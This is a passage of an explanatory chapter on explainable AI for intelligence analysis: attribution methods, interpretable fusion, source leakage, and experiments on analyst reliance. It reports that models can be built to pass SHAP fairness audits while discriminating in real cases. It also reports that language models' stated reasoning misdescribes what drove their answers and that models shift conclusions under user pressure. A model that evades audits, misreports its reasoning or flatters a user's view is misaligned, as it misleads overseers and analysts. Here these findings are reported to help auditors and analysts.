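The usual way to check an explanation is a deletion test. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and sees whether the output changes more than when she removes low-ranked or random ones. In the warehouse case, Integrated Gradients ranks the informant first, but deleting his report lowers the probability by only 0.12, while deleting the image lowers it by 0.33, so Integrated Gradients seems to fail. If the tester knows that the informant's report and the intercept overlap and deletes both, the probability drops by 0.38, and Integrated Gradients seems to pass. The test also favours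 the leave-one-out method, because both measure the same thing.

Some researchers retrain the model without the deleted input, so that it never has to handle an unfamiliar gap. This measures how well the job can be done without that source, whereas Shapley values divide up the performance of the model in use. *Efficient Multimodal Beam Prediction for Real-World 6G UAV Communications via Image-Position-Synthetic Fusion* (2026) reports both for a system that picks radio beams for drones. The full system was right 87% of the time, with 54 points credited to images, 30 to synthetic data and 3 to chance. When the researchers corrupted the images, the images' share fell and the synthetic data's share rose. An agency deciding whether to keep paying for a satellite needs the retrained comparison, while an analyst explaining yesterday's assessment needs shares calculated for that day's conditions.

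Another check replaces the model's parameters with random numbers. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot describe anything the model learned. A heat map that outlines the truck just as neatly for a random network is probably tracing edges in the photograph. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, note that some explanation methods for neural networks fail such basic checks.

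A deceptive supplier could still pass these tests. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on a protected characteristic in real cases but not in the artificial cases that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. A supplier could hide a fusion system's reliance on nationality in the same way. Auditors can make this harder by altering cases realistically, for instance by replacing a report with a plausible alternative rather than a blank, and by not announcing which explanation method they will use.

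### Fusion models built to be readable

A reviewer needs none of these methods if the model can be read directly. In an additive log-odds model, such as the logistic combiner, each source contributes one term. On the log-odds scale, that term is the source's Shapley value and also the effect of leaving it out, provided that both compare the source with a score of zero. The plain version cannot represent the overlap between the informant and the intercept, but engineers can add a term for it:

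−2.20 (prior) + 1.39 (image) + 1.61 (informant) + 1.10 (intercept) − 1.10 (overlap) = 0.80

Log-odds of 0.80 correspond to a probability of 0.69. This explains the intercept better than 0 or 0.09 does, because it shows that the intercept is decent evidence and that the informant has already supplied the same evidence.

Even when a system shows its weights, they need interpretation. *FACTS-MAS* (2026), a forecasting system, combines several forecasters, weighting each by its past accuracy. It defines a forecaster's contribution as its weight multiplied by the change it predicts from the last known value, so a forecaster that only repeats that value has a contribution of zero. Its designers warn that a low weight need not mean poor or duplicated evidence, because the software may have failed to extract the useful information from it.

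Bayesian networks show overlap between sources in a diagram. Each circle is something that may or may not be true, each arrow leads from a cause to an effect, and each circle has a table of probabilities. For the warehouse, arrows would run from "missiles" to "trucks in the image" and to "driver tells the story", with further arrows from the story to the intercept and the informant. If the driver tells such a story in 50% of cases with missiles and 10% of cases without, and the other two can only repeat it, the ratio is 5 however many people pass it on. The network gives 0.69 without any special correction. But somebody has to suspect the shared origin before it can be drawn, and the tables grow quickly when one circle has many causes. Ribeiro and colleagues think specialists may be able to interpret small networks, while laypeople may prefer a short list of weighted inputs.

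The Choquet integral assigns a weight to every group of sources as well as to every single source. It sorts the sources from the highest score to the lowest, then gives each one the weight that it adds to the group already counted:

output = h₁g(A₁) + h₂[g(A₂) − g(A₁)] + h₃[g(A₃) − g(A₂)]

Here h₁ is the highest score, A₁ is the source that gave it, A₂ is the top two sources together, and so on. Suppose the group weights g are 0.4 for the image, 0.4 for the informant, 0.3 for the intercept, 1.0 for image and informant, 0.7 for image and intercept, 0.4 for informant and intercept, and 1.0 for all three. If the image scores 0.8, the informant 0.6 and the intercept 0.5, the output is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × (1.0 − 0.4) + 0.5 × (1.0 − 1.0), or 0.68. The intercept adds nothing because the image and informant both score higher and already have a combined weight of 1.0.

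Two indices summarise the group weights. The importance index applies the Shapley calculation to these weights and gives the image 0.50, the informant 0.35 and the intercept 0.15. The interaction index measures how much more two sources contribute jointly than separately, averaged over the presence or absence of the other sources. It is −0.30 for the informant and the intercept, a sign of redundancy, and +0.20 for the image and the informant, a sign that they are worth more as a pair. It is zero for the image and the intercept.

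Islam, Anderson and colleagues (2019) showed in *Enabling Explainable Fusion in Deep Learning with Fuzzy Integral Neural Networks* that a network can learn such weights. They used one to combine seven image-recognition networks on two sets of aerial and satellite pictures. Average accuracy rose from 96.5% for the best single network to 97.4% on one set, and from 96.1% to 97.3% on the other. The indices showed that the learned rule was close to a plain average, since all seven networks had nearly equal importance and almost no interaction. They also showed a fault in the data. Most of the time every network's output was completely certain, which left little to learn about settling disagreements. All seven networks used the same pictures, so the test is weak evidence about combining an image with an informant's report. The number of group weights also doubles with each new source, reaching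 1,024 for ten.

### Rudin's argument and the reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation of a black box cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. So the explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are structured and meaningful in themselves.

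Tomsett and colleagues, who studied decision-making in military coalitions, accept that this view might rule out neural networks for high-stakes decisions. They reply that neural networks do well on images, audio, sensor streams and ordinary language, where nobody knows how to specify the useful features by hand. Coalition operations depend on that kind of data, and a readable model that misses half the launchers would be a poor choice for them.

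Rudin's argument is stronger for the step that combines sources than for the step that reads them, because the combining step has a few named inputs and an analyst can argue about each. An agency can therefore use a neural network to read the image and pass its score to an additive model or a small Bayesian network. It should compare the result with a fully learned model on the same cases. If the interpretable version is much less accurate, late fusion has probably discarded details that connect the sources, which is its usual weakness.

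The network that classifies the image still needs checking. In an example from Tomsett and colleagues, an analyst sees from the explanation for a vehicle label that the network relied on the camouflage pattern. She discounts the label because she knows the enemy paints several types of vehicle that way. When the enemy introduces a new pattern, however, the explanation may be meaningless because the network was not trained on anything like it. The system then has to warn her that the input is unfamiliar, because attributions do not show this.

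### Citations, ablation and stated reasons in language models

Analysts who use a language model have three easily confused kinds of explanation. A citation links a sentence to a report. Ablation means running the model again without a report. Stated reasoning is the model's own text about what it relied on.

Citations are the most useful for checking facts. *Where did you get that?* (2025) tested software that takes a summary written by a model and finds source sentences that support each sentence in it. Analysts preferred a method that compares meanings numerically over one that tests whether one sentence implies another. One version offered three supporting sentences, because a summary sentence may combine several source sentences. A match shows that a report supports the summary sentence, but not that the model used that report to write it.

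Ablation measures how much an assessment depends on a source, but overlapping reports distort the result, as they did in the warehouse case. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested four models on long documents that stated the same fact more than once, for instance in a chart and in the text. When they covered the place that a benchmark listed as the evidence, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, 20–53% did. For 41–56% of the correct answers, covering only the listed place would have made it look unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact it contained. These percentages are based on only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers had chosen cases with copies. Intelligence reports often repeat one another, but the rate for ordinary ones could be much lower or higher.

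Yuan and colleagues also tried ContextCite, which, like LIME, removes passages at random and fits a simple formula to the results. When a copy was present, the original passage got about a third of its usual score, because the copies shared the credit. Removing all the copies together solves that problem but still cannot show which copy the model read.

Shapley values can also be used here. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates them for each retrieved document and each piece of the answer, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by dividing the finished answer into key points and using another language model to rate how well each source supports each point. In its tests, the results were closer to the full calculation than those from leaving one source out. But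 it mainly scores support for a finished text, so it has the same weakness as citations.

A model's stated reasoning is the easiest explanation to obtain and the hardest to trust. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models that handle images and text only part of the evidence for a question. They asked each model whether the missing part would change its answer, then supplied it. When the task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, the missing part changed the median model's answer in 70% of cases. The median model predicted a change in at most 9.6% of cases on any task. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answers changed.

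The models' explanations were also wrong about evidence the models already had. On the film task, the explanations described the text alone as enough for 49% of answers, but it reproduced the answer only 25.5% of the time. They described both inputs as necessary for 14% of answers, when the actual figure was 38%. An analyst who reads "this judgement rests mainly on the intercept" should bear those figures in mind, although film posters are very different from satellite images.

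Part of the gap came from the wording of the prompts, which included a hint that repeating the same answer was normal. Removing this hint for two of the models raised predicted changes on the film task from about 10% to 32%. In most of the reworded tests, the models still predicted too few changes. The main tests used models without extended reasoning, but repeating them on two models with extended reasoning gave the same pattern.

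Other results that Javadov and colleagues cite are mixed. Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that models' explanations can leave out cues that demonstrably drove their answers. Parcalabescu and Frank found in 2025 that images contributed more to a model's explanation than to the answer it was explaining. However, Mayne and colleagues found in 2026 that models' explanations help predict how they will behave in related cases. Researchers also dispute the terms. Parcalabescu and Frank hold that tests of this kind show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not what happened inside it. For an analyst, inconsistency is reason enough to reject an explanation. A stated reason is useful as a hypothesis, which she can test by removing the reports it names and any others with the same origin.

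### What an explanation can give away

An explanation can expose a protected source even if it omits his name, because a reader may be able to work out how much the hidden evidence counted. Suppose an analyst is allowed to see the image but not the human reporting. She knows that the prior is 0.10 and that the image has a likelihood ratio of 4, which together give a probability of 0.31. If the system shows 0.69, she can divide the odds and find that the hidden evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5. This is even easier with methods whose shares add up to the total, because she can subtract the visible shares to find the missing one.

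Less precise output reduces the leak. If the system shows only "likely", the hidden ratio could be anything from 2.75 to 9. But repeated explanations can undo this, because an adversary who obtained a month of them could compare the days when human reporting counted heavily with the list of people who were at the warehouse just before. A tool that lets users switch sources off at will is even riskier, so agencies should restrict and log its use.

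An explanation can also show an adversary how to fool the model. If he learns that the image is decisive, he can build a roof over the loading bay, and if he learns that the network recognises camouflage, he can repaint. Counterfactuals are the most dangerous kind, because a statement like "without visible trucks this would be unlikely" shows him what to hide. Explanations of the model's general behaviour need more protection than an explanation of one case, because they stay useful to him until the agency changes the model.

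An explanation can reveal a secret source or how the model analyzes images, and hiding one does not hide the other. For example, "a sensitive source reported missiles" strongly suggests that there is a spy, but reveals nothing about how the model analyzes images. Saying that "the image was decisive because of the netting on the trucks" protects the spy but shows that the model relied on the netting.

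### An explanation in layers

An agency can respect both limits by preparing explanations of the same assessment at several levels of detail. For the warehouse they might look like this:

| Reader | What the explanation contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Official | "The warehouse is likely to hold missiles. The judgement depends on imagery and on other reporting that probably has a single origin." A separate sentence gives the analytic confidence. | Numbers, the type of the other reporting, what the image showed |
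| Analyst | Two strands, imagery and reporting. Without either one, the judgement falls to "unlikely". The grades and text of every report she may read, and a mark where something is missing. | Identities, shares of single sources, the model's general habits |
| Reviewer with full access | All eight outputs, the provenance of each report, every attribution with its method and comparison, the results of the faithfulness tests, the model version | Nothing |

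Grouping the reports into strands avoids the misleading zero for the intercept and hides how much one person contributed, at least when the strand contains several people. The upper layers are also short enough to read under pressure. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns against explanations that amount to "soliloquies" and advises leaving long ones for quieter moments before a decision or for reviews afterwards.

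The arrangement depends on two rules. An upper layer may leave things out, but it may never give a false reason, even to protect a source, because an official who learns of one invented reason will doubt all the others. The reviewer must also confirm that each shorter version agrees with the full record. If the reporting strand rests on one untested source, the reviewer can require the analyst to lower the stated confidence without explaining why.

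Sometimes any description of the sourcing could expose a source. If the whole assessment comes from a single spy, even "this rests on one source" may identify him to anyone who knows how few people had the information. The agency can then brief the official in person, or send the assessment with low confidence and a note that it cannot explain the basis. If it sent the assessment with high confidence and no explanation, it would be asking the official to rely on a judgement he cannot question.

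## Whether explanations help analysts judge better

An explanation may not improve an analyst's judgment, even if it describes the model faithfully and protects every source. She may be too busy to read it, or it may persuade her most when the system is wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on explanations with ordinary volunteers, but few with working intelligence analysts. The two most relevant experiments with analysts had 10 and 23 participants.

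### Trust and appropriate reliance

Tomsett and colleagues define trust narrowly, as how far a person believes that a system's outputs are correct or useful for the task at hand. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves that belief. A designer can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy, for example by giving it a more professional-looking screen.

An agency should aim for appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose a system answers yes or no to the question "does this warehouse hold missiles?" for 100 warehouses and is right about 80 of them. Whenever the analyst rejects its answer, she gives the opposite one. With invented numbers, three versions of the system might work out like this:

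| | Correct answers she accepts (of 80) | Wrong answers she accepts (of 20) | Agreement with the system | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76 | 16 | 92% | 80% |
| Persuasive explanation | 79 | 19 | 98% | 80% |
| Useful explanation | 76 | 8 | 84% | 88% |

A persuasive explanation can score higher than a useful one on a questionnaire about trust, even if it doesn't improve the analyst's accuracy. A useful explanation may make her agree with the system less often. A study therefore has to count separately how often analysts accept the system's errors and how often they reject its correct answers, which is possible only if someone knows the correct answers.

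Accepting a wrong output and discounting a correct signal have both killed people. During the Iraq war, the Patriot missile system identified allied jets as enemy aircraft, and its operators approved the attack it recommended (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, 2024). In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Officers had reported that the aircraft was descending to attack, although its transponder indicated a commercial flight (Dreslin and Baweja, *Yes, No, Maybe So*, 2025).

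People's stated trust in AI is also a poor guide to how they use it. Dreslin and Baweja summarise a 2024 experiment in which people relied on AI more, but less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain. Their stated trust varied less with the type of task than their behaviour did.

### What analysts ask for

For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed seven experienced defence intelligence analysts about one memorable task each, from start to finish. They excluded one interview because that analyst had a very different role. Four of the remaining six described keeping a trail from their judgements and caveats back to the source reports. Four described ways of testing how credible or likely a hypothesis was, and four relied on colleagues to challenge their conclusions. Analysts have to defend their claims to others, so an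 explanation they cannot repeat to a sceptical colleague is of limited use.

The interviews also raised a problem that better explanations cannot solve. Analysts learn what is normal in their field by reading many routine reports. If software extracts the names and places from those reports into a database, the analyst saves time but stops learning what is normal. She is then less likely to notice odd outputs, so the software may gradually weaken the skill she needs to catch its errors. Hepenstal and colleagues inferred this from the interviews and did not measure it, but it seems likely, particularly for analysts who start their careers with such software.

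Other British researchers call for explanations that analysts can use and question. In *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021) wrote guidelines for CREST, a security research centre that the British intelligence agencies partly fund. The first is that an explanation should include the relevant causes. A companion CREST guide, *AI and system developers*, recommends letting analysts put their own counterfactual questions to a model. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the Alan Turing Institute found that technical work on explanation concentrates on mathematics, while how analysts handle an output depends heavily on their working context.

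Analysts' enthusiasm for a tool is limited evidence that it improves their judgement. In *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022) had analysts compare a research prototype called CISpaces with the software they already used. The results suggested that analysts intended to adopt CISpaces, and the researchers traced its main drawbacks to poor integration with organisational standards rather than to the technology. But analysts could want a tool because it makes their work easier, even if it doesn't make that work more accurate.

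### Ten analysts and a missing link

In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) tested whether analysts reason better when they know how a system searches. Their ten participants came from the British police, the National Crime Agency, the armed forces and the prison service. Each had to work out who owned a mobile phone that had exchanged the message "I'll buy the gun" with a known criminal's phone.

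The analysts put questions to Pan, a system that retrieves links between people, phones, vehicles and organisations. Its designers had based its functions on 658 questions they identified in interviews with four analysts about past investigations. All ten participants saw the results as a network diagram. Five could also read about the purpose and limits of each search. One kind of search, for example, found only connections of up to three steps.

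One analyst without the descriptions was unaware of the three-step limit, assumed that a search for "connections" would return every indirect link, and so discounted a key suspect. An analyst with the descriptions first assumed that if Pan showed no path between two people, none existed, but ten seconds later he had read about the limit and corrected himself.

The five with descriptions formed a hypothesis sooner and paused less often for more than three minutes between questions (p = 0.009). They also made fewer mistaken remarks about the system (p = 0.005) and more correct ones (p = 0.042). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the descriptions had no effect. They did not understand the case itself significantly better. Because the researchers ran five tests, a strict correction would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and the first two results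 would meet it but the third would not.

All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported, and the case had no confirmed answer, so the experiment cannot show that the descriptions made conclusions more accurate. It is still the most encouraging evidence from working analysts, because the descriptions prevented a specific and serious mistake. They also warned analysts about links that Pan had never looked for, whereas attributions cover only the reports that a system used.

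### A scorecard based on the analytic standards

Blasch and colleagues' Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) applies Directive 203's nine standards to software. Salehi and colleagues, who included two of the scorecard's designers, scored each criterion from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) instead of 0 to 3, so totals range from 9 to 36.

To test the scorecard, they built two versions of READIT, a program that sorts news reports into topics and summarises them. They designed the richer version to score high and the plainer one to score low. Homeland Security analysts then rated the version they had used:

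| Criterion | Question for the rater: how well can the system... | Main addition in the richer version | Richer | Plainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | identify the sources and methods behind its results? | Descriptions of the data, original documents | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| Uncertainty | indicate and explain how uncertain its results are? | Numerical scores for keywords and similar topics | 2.91 | 2.42* |
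| Distinguishing | separate its results from the underlying data? | Original text as well as summaries | 3.27 | 2.25 |
| Alternatives | identify and assess other plausible results? | A second way to order the topics | 2.91 | 1.25 |
| Relevance | give users information and insight? | Filters by place and topic | 3.18 | 3.17* |
| Logic | help users understand how it reached its results? | An account of how it prepared the data | 3.18 | 2.25 |
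| Change | show whether results differ from earlier analysis? | Similar searches by other agencies | 2.82 | 1.75 |
| Accuracy | make the most accurate judgements possible? | Test results, full documents for checking | 3.18 | 1.92 |
| Visualization | use pictures that clarify the message? | An interactive chart of topics | 3.09 | 2.42* |

(An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

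The scorecard's questions are sensible and use terms that analysts already know, but most of them concern what a system displays. In an early trial by Blasch and colleagues, a tool got full marks for alternatives because it listed its top 20 assessments, all of which could be wrong. A tool that matched chat messages to video got zero on the same criterion, which the researchers considered acceptable because real-time reporting leaves little time for options. An agency that bought a system on its scorecard total alone would therefore know little about the system's error rate. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (2021) calls the scorecard a "notional checklist" and recommends measuring performance as well.

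### What the scorecard's validation found

READIT was the smaller of two experiments. In the other, 146 airport security officers judged 80 pairs of faces using Facewise, which compares the photograph on an identity document with one apparently taken at the checkpoint. Salehi and colleagues randomly assigned 73 officers to each of two versions of the tool. The richer version added a confidence percentage, warnings about doubtful documents and a page of details.

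The 23 analysts had about an hour to find a terrorist threat in past news about a fictional city called Vastopolis and describe it in 250 words. The news included groups of misleading stories that pointed to other plausible threats. Eleven analysts used the richer version of READIT and twelve used the plainer one. Two researchers marked each report from 1 to 5 against the known answer. They agreed about 74% of the time and used the lower mark when they disagreed.

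| | Officers: richer | Officers: plainer | p | Analysts: richer | Analysts: plainer | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | < 0.001 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Trust, first questionnaire (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
| Trust, second questionnaire (1–7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.135 |
| Perceived risk (1–5) | 2.67 | 3.10 | 0.021 | 2.55 | 3.33 | 0.05 |
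| Average response time (seconds) | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.010 | 274 | 214 | 0.137 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 0.097 | 2.82 of 5 | 3.33 of 5 | 0.505 |

People generally trusted the richer versions more, though only one of the four overall trust comparisons was statistically significant. Neither group performed significantly better with the richer version, and the analysts who used it wrote slightly worse reports on average.

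The experiment did not show that the richer READIT improved analysts' judgments, but it leaves open whether the extra information helps or harms. The reports varied so much that the likely range (the 95% confidence interval) for the true effect runs from about 2.1 points worse to 1.1 points better, on a scale only four points wide. An experiment of this size would usually miss any effect smaller than about two points. To detect a true difference of half a point four times in five, researchers would need nearly 200 analysts per version. Recruiting 25 for this experiment was already hard, and two of them dropped out.

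The officers' result is more precise. The richer Facewise could have made them anywhere from about half a percentage point less accurate to four and a half points more accurate. The experiment rules out a large benefit, but a gain of two or three points is still possible and would be useful at an airport.

The gap between trust and trustworthiness is easiest to see in Facewise. Both versions used the same algorithm, which had been right 95% of the time in earlier tests but only about 56% of the time on a set of difficult faces. The team chose difficult faces for at least half of the 80 pairs. Yet officers who used the richer version reported more trust and rated the system's accuracy higher (2.82 against 2.42). Some of the extra trust may have been justified, because a display that reveals low confidence makes a weak algorithm safer to use. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did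 not test whether trust matched the system's performance.

Their evidence that the scorecard measures trust has a related weakness. Each scorecard question came with a description of the relevant feature, and in the plainer version the description often stated what was missing, so raters could hardly avoid scoring it lower. The same people then answered the trust questionnaires in the same session, so anyone in a generous mood would have raised both results. The researchers reply that the raters did not help design the systems or the scorecard. This removes one kind of bias but does not show that the ratings would be the same without the descriptions.

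The topic bubbles in the richer version of READIT may have misled people. Volunteers in a pilot took the largest bubbles to be the most important, when size only showed how often a topic appeared. The team explained this in a training video but did not check whether the analysts had understood it. Drawing attention to frequency is risky in intelligence analysis because a rare report can matter more than a common one.

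### Evidence from other human-AI teams

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs. It can lead an analyst to act on a false alert, or to miss a target because the machine didn't flag it. An explanation can help her question a false alert. It rarely helps with a missed target, because the system has produced no output to explain, which is one reason Pan's descriptions of its limits were valuable.

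A little knowledge of AI may be riskier than none. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported in 2024 on an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may differ among analysts. But an agency should not assume that a short introductory course will make its staff more careful.

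Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of AI explanations in 2021 on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. They chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants, which gave each a chance to correct the other's mistakes. People working with AI did better than people or AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the warehouse example.

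A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. The shortfall was small, about 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, and better on tasks that involved creating something. They also did better when people alone outperformed the AI, presumably because those people could tell when to overrule it. Whether the AI gave an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference.

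Four years earlier, Tomsett and colleagues had cited studies in which such teams did better than either member alone. Those results still stand, but the meta-analysis shows that they are not typical. Its comparison also matters less in intelligence, because an agency that requires an analyst to sign each assessment is choosing between an analyst with software and one without it. On that comparison, the average result is better with the software. Neither READIT nor Facewise had a group that worked without AI, so those experiments cannot show whether the systems helped.

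An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes less effort than doing the task again. An analyst can follow a link to an informant's report and see in a minute that he never mentioned missiles. She can't check a statement that the image contributed 0.29 to the probability in the same way unless she already has some idea of how much it should contribute.

### Language models as advisers

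Language models can easily produce persuasive explanations, because they can give fluent supporting detail for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This fits the argument about checking, since sources and contradictions both give the reader something to test. The results may not apply to intelligence analysis, because the participants were not analysts and factual questions are closer to puzzles than to mysteries.

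Researchers are also testing what an explanation should be about. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes earlier findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting. Its fact-checking experiment compares explanations of a verdict with explanations of why the model is uncertain about it, and examines people's actual reliance as well as what they report. Explanations of uncertainty seem more promising for intelligence work. An analyst who reads that "the two reports disagree about the date" knows what to check, but she may stop checking if she reads that "both reports support this."

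The analyst can also influence the model. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading language models on artificial data with known answers. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed towards a particular answer. If an analyst asks for the evidence that a warehouse holds missiles, a capable model may repeat her suspicion as though it were an independent judgement. Choosing the model with the highest benchmark score would not prevent this and might make it worse. A simple precaution is to ask the question in neutral terms first, then ask for the case for and against, and keep all the answers.

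None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts. The most relevant planned study is at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where Dreslin and Baweja intended to interview analysts from four American national laboratories about how they handle uncertainty and show them model outputs that express it in different ways. The interviews had not begun when the plan was published in July 2025. The interviews could reveal which formats analysts prefer or misread, but the researchers leave a controlled test of trust, reliance and accuracy to future work.

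### Remedies and what they cost

One method has the analyst record her own judgement before she sees the system's. Both versions of Facewise required this, because the team had found in an earlier study that it increased accuracy, so comparing the two versions cannot show its effect. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice, with 199 volunteers. These methods reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that chose tools by user preference would probably reject them.

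A first judgement also creates a record. If an agency later learns the truth, it can count how often the system moved analysts from a right answer to a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. But an analyst who has committed herself in writing may refuse to change her mind when the system is right, and the agency could find those cases in the record too.

Dreslin and Baweja review several encouraging studies on showing users a system's uncertainty. In one, novices who saw how uncertain a prediction was slowed down and relied on it less blindly. In another, people lost less trust after a failure if the system had disclosed its uncertainty beforehand. Medical experts looked at more of the contentious cases when software flagged likely disagreements among experts and gave arguments for each side. The one study they cite on formats for intelligence analysis is less encouraging. Analysts responded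 slightly better to probabilities expressed in words than to graphics, but were inconsistent with every format.

The number also has to measure how likely a conclusion is to be wrong. READIT's scores instead described how characteristic a word was of a topic and how similar two topics were. Analysts did not rate the version with those scores significantly higher on uncertainty.

Directive 203 already requires analysts to examine other explanations, but the evidence for formal methods of doing so is weak. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use, or not use, a standard technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. It had mixed effects on the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view, and may have increased inconsistency and error. Software can produce alternatives quickly, but they have to be different explanations.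 READIT's alternative only reordered the same topics, so it could not have suggested a different culprit, yet it improved READIT's rating more than any other feature.

An analyst trained to know that a model confuses missile trucks with bridging equipment can look for that mistake. Tomsett and colleagues cite work on how people learn where a system starts to make errors, but warn that analysts in a military coalition may have to use unfamiliar systems on unfamiliar data. Training also goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model. Brief notes next to each output, like Pan's, may therefore work better than an annual course, provided someone updates them with every version.

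| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Good for reducing over-reliance among volunteers; little from analysts | The analyst has to consider the case before seeing the answer |
| Showing uncertainty | Mixed; better for caution and trust than for accuracy | Small for one number; Facewise's whole package of extras added 2 seconds per decision |
| Prompting for alternatives | Weak or mixed, including among analysts | Minutes to hours, depending on the method |
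| Notes on the system's limits | One encouraging experiment with ten analysts | They reached a hypothesis sooner |
| Training on known failures | Plausible, but little direct evidence | Initial training, then more after each new version |

Small delays add up. An officer who spent a 30-minute shift only on Facewise decisions would make about 159 with the plainer version and 135 with the richer one. The READIT analysts took a minute longer per response on average with the richer version, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

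Making a first judgement on every case would take far more time. An analyst who receives 40 alerts a day and needs ten minutes to form a view of each would spend nearly seven hours before looking at any of the system's answers. An agency could instead ask for a first judgement on four alerts chosen at random, which would take 40 minutes. The sample would show whether she relies on the system appropriately, but would not protect her from errors in the other 36. For an assessment that she has to sign, ten minutes is a small part of the work, so she should write down her own view first every time.

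## How an automated assessment shapes a decision

Once an analyst has compared the software's answer with her own, she can do little more from her desk. The official who makes the decision will probably see neither answer. He gets an edited assessment and then a spoken briefing, and qualifications can be lost at every stage. In a fast-moving operation, some stages are skipped and one person approves the software's output directly.

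### How a probability becomes a fact

Take the version of the warehouse case in which the intercept repeats the informant's story and the system gives a probability of 0.69. An invented but fairly ordinary route to a decision might look like this:

| Stage | What the next person receives | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| System score | 0.69, the dates of all the items, and a warning that the human reporting probably has one origin | How the model performs on cases unlike its training data |
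| Analyst's note | "Likely. One image, four days old, and one untested informant, whose story the intercept probably repeats. Low confidence." | The number, the model version, the fact that software did the combining |
| Finished assessment | "The warehouse is likely to hold missiles. We have low confidence in this judgement." | The age of the image, the untested informant, the shared origin |
| Briefing | "We think they're keeping missiles there." | The probability and the confidence |
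| Decision | An entry on a target list: "missile storage site" | Any sign that this was a judgement |

Details about an assessment's reliability can be lost on the way to a decision without anyone lying. The analyst leaves out the model version because nobody asked for it, the editor has only one page, and the briefer has only two minutes. The database behind the target list has a field for the type of site but none for a probability. Because Directive 203 bars analysts from putting confidence and probability in the same sentence, a hurried briefer can drop the second sentence and leave the first intact.

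Expressing a probability in words also makes it less precise. On the American scale, judgements of 0.56 and 0.79 are both "likely", so an official who would act on the higher but not the lower cannot tell them apart. The word can also mean different things to allies, because the American "likely" goes up to 80% and the British one stops at 75%.

Lost probabilities do the most damage when a decision depends on several judgements at once. Suppose a strike on the warehouse makes sense only if it holds missiles (0.69), the missiles will still be there tonight (0.85) and no civilians will be inside (0.90). Directive 203 would call the first "likely" and the other two "very likely". If the three are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

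0.69 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.53

which is "roughly even". An official who hears three plain statements has no reason to do this multiplication.

A hardened label can also re-enter the system that produced it. If the fusion software later reads "missile storage site" in the database and treats it as a new source with a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds rise from 20/9 to 100/9 and the probability from 0.69 to 0.92, even though no new evidence has arrived. Software can prevent this only if the label is still stored with its provenance.

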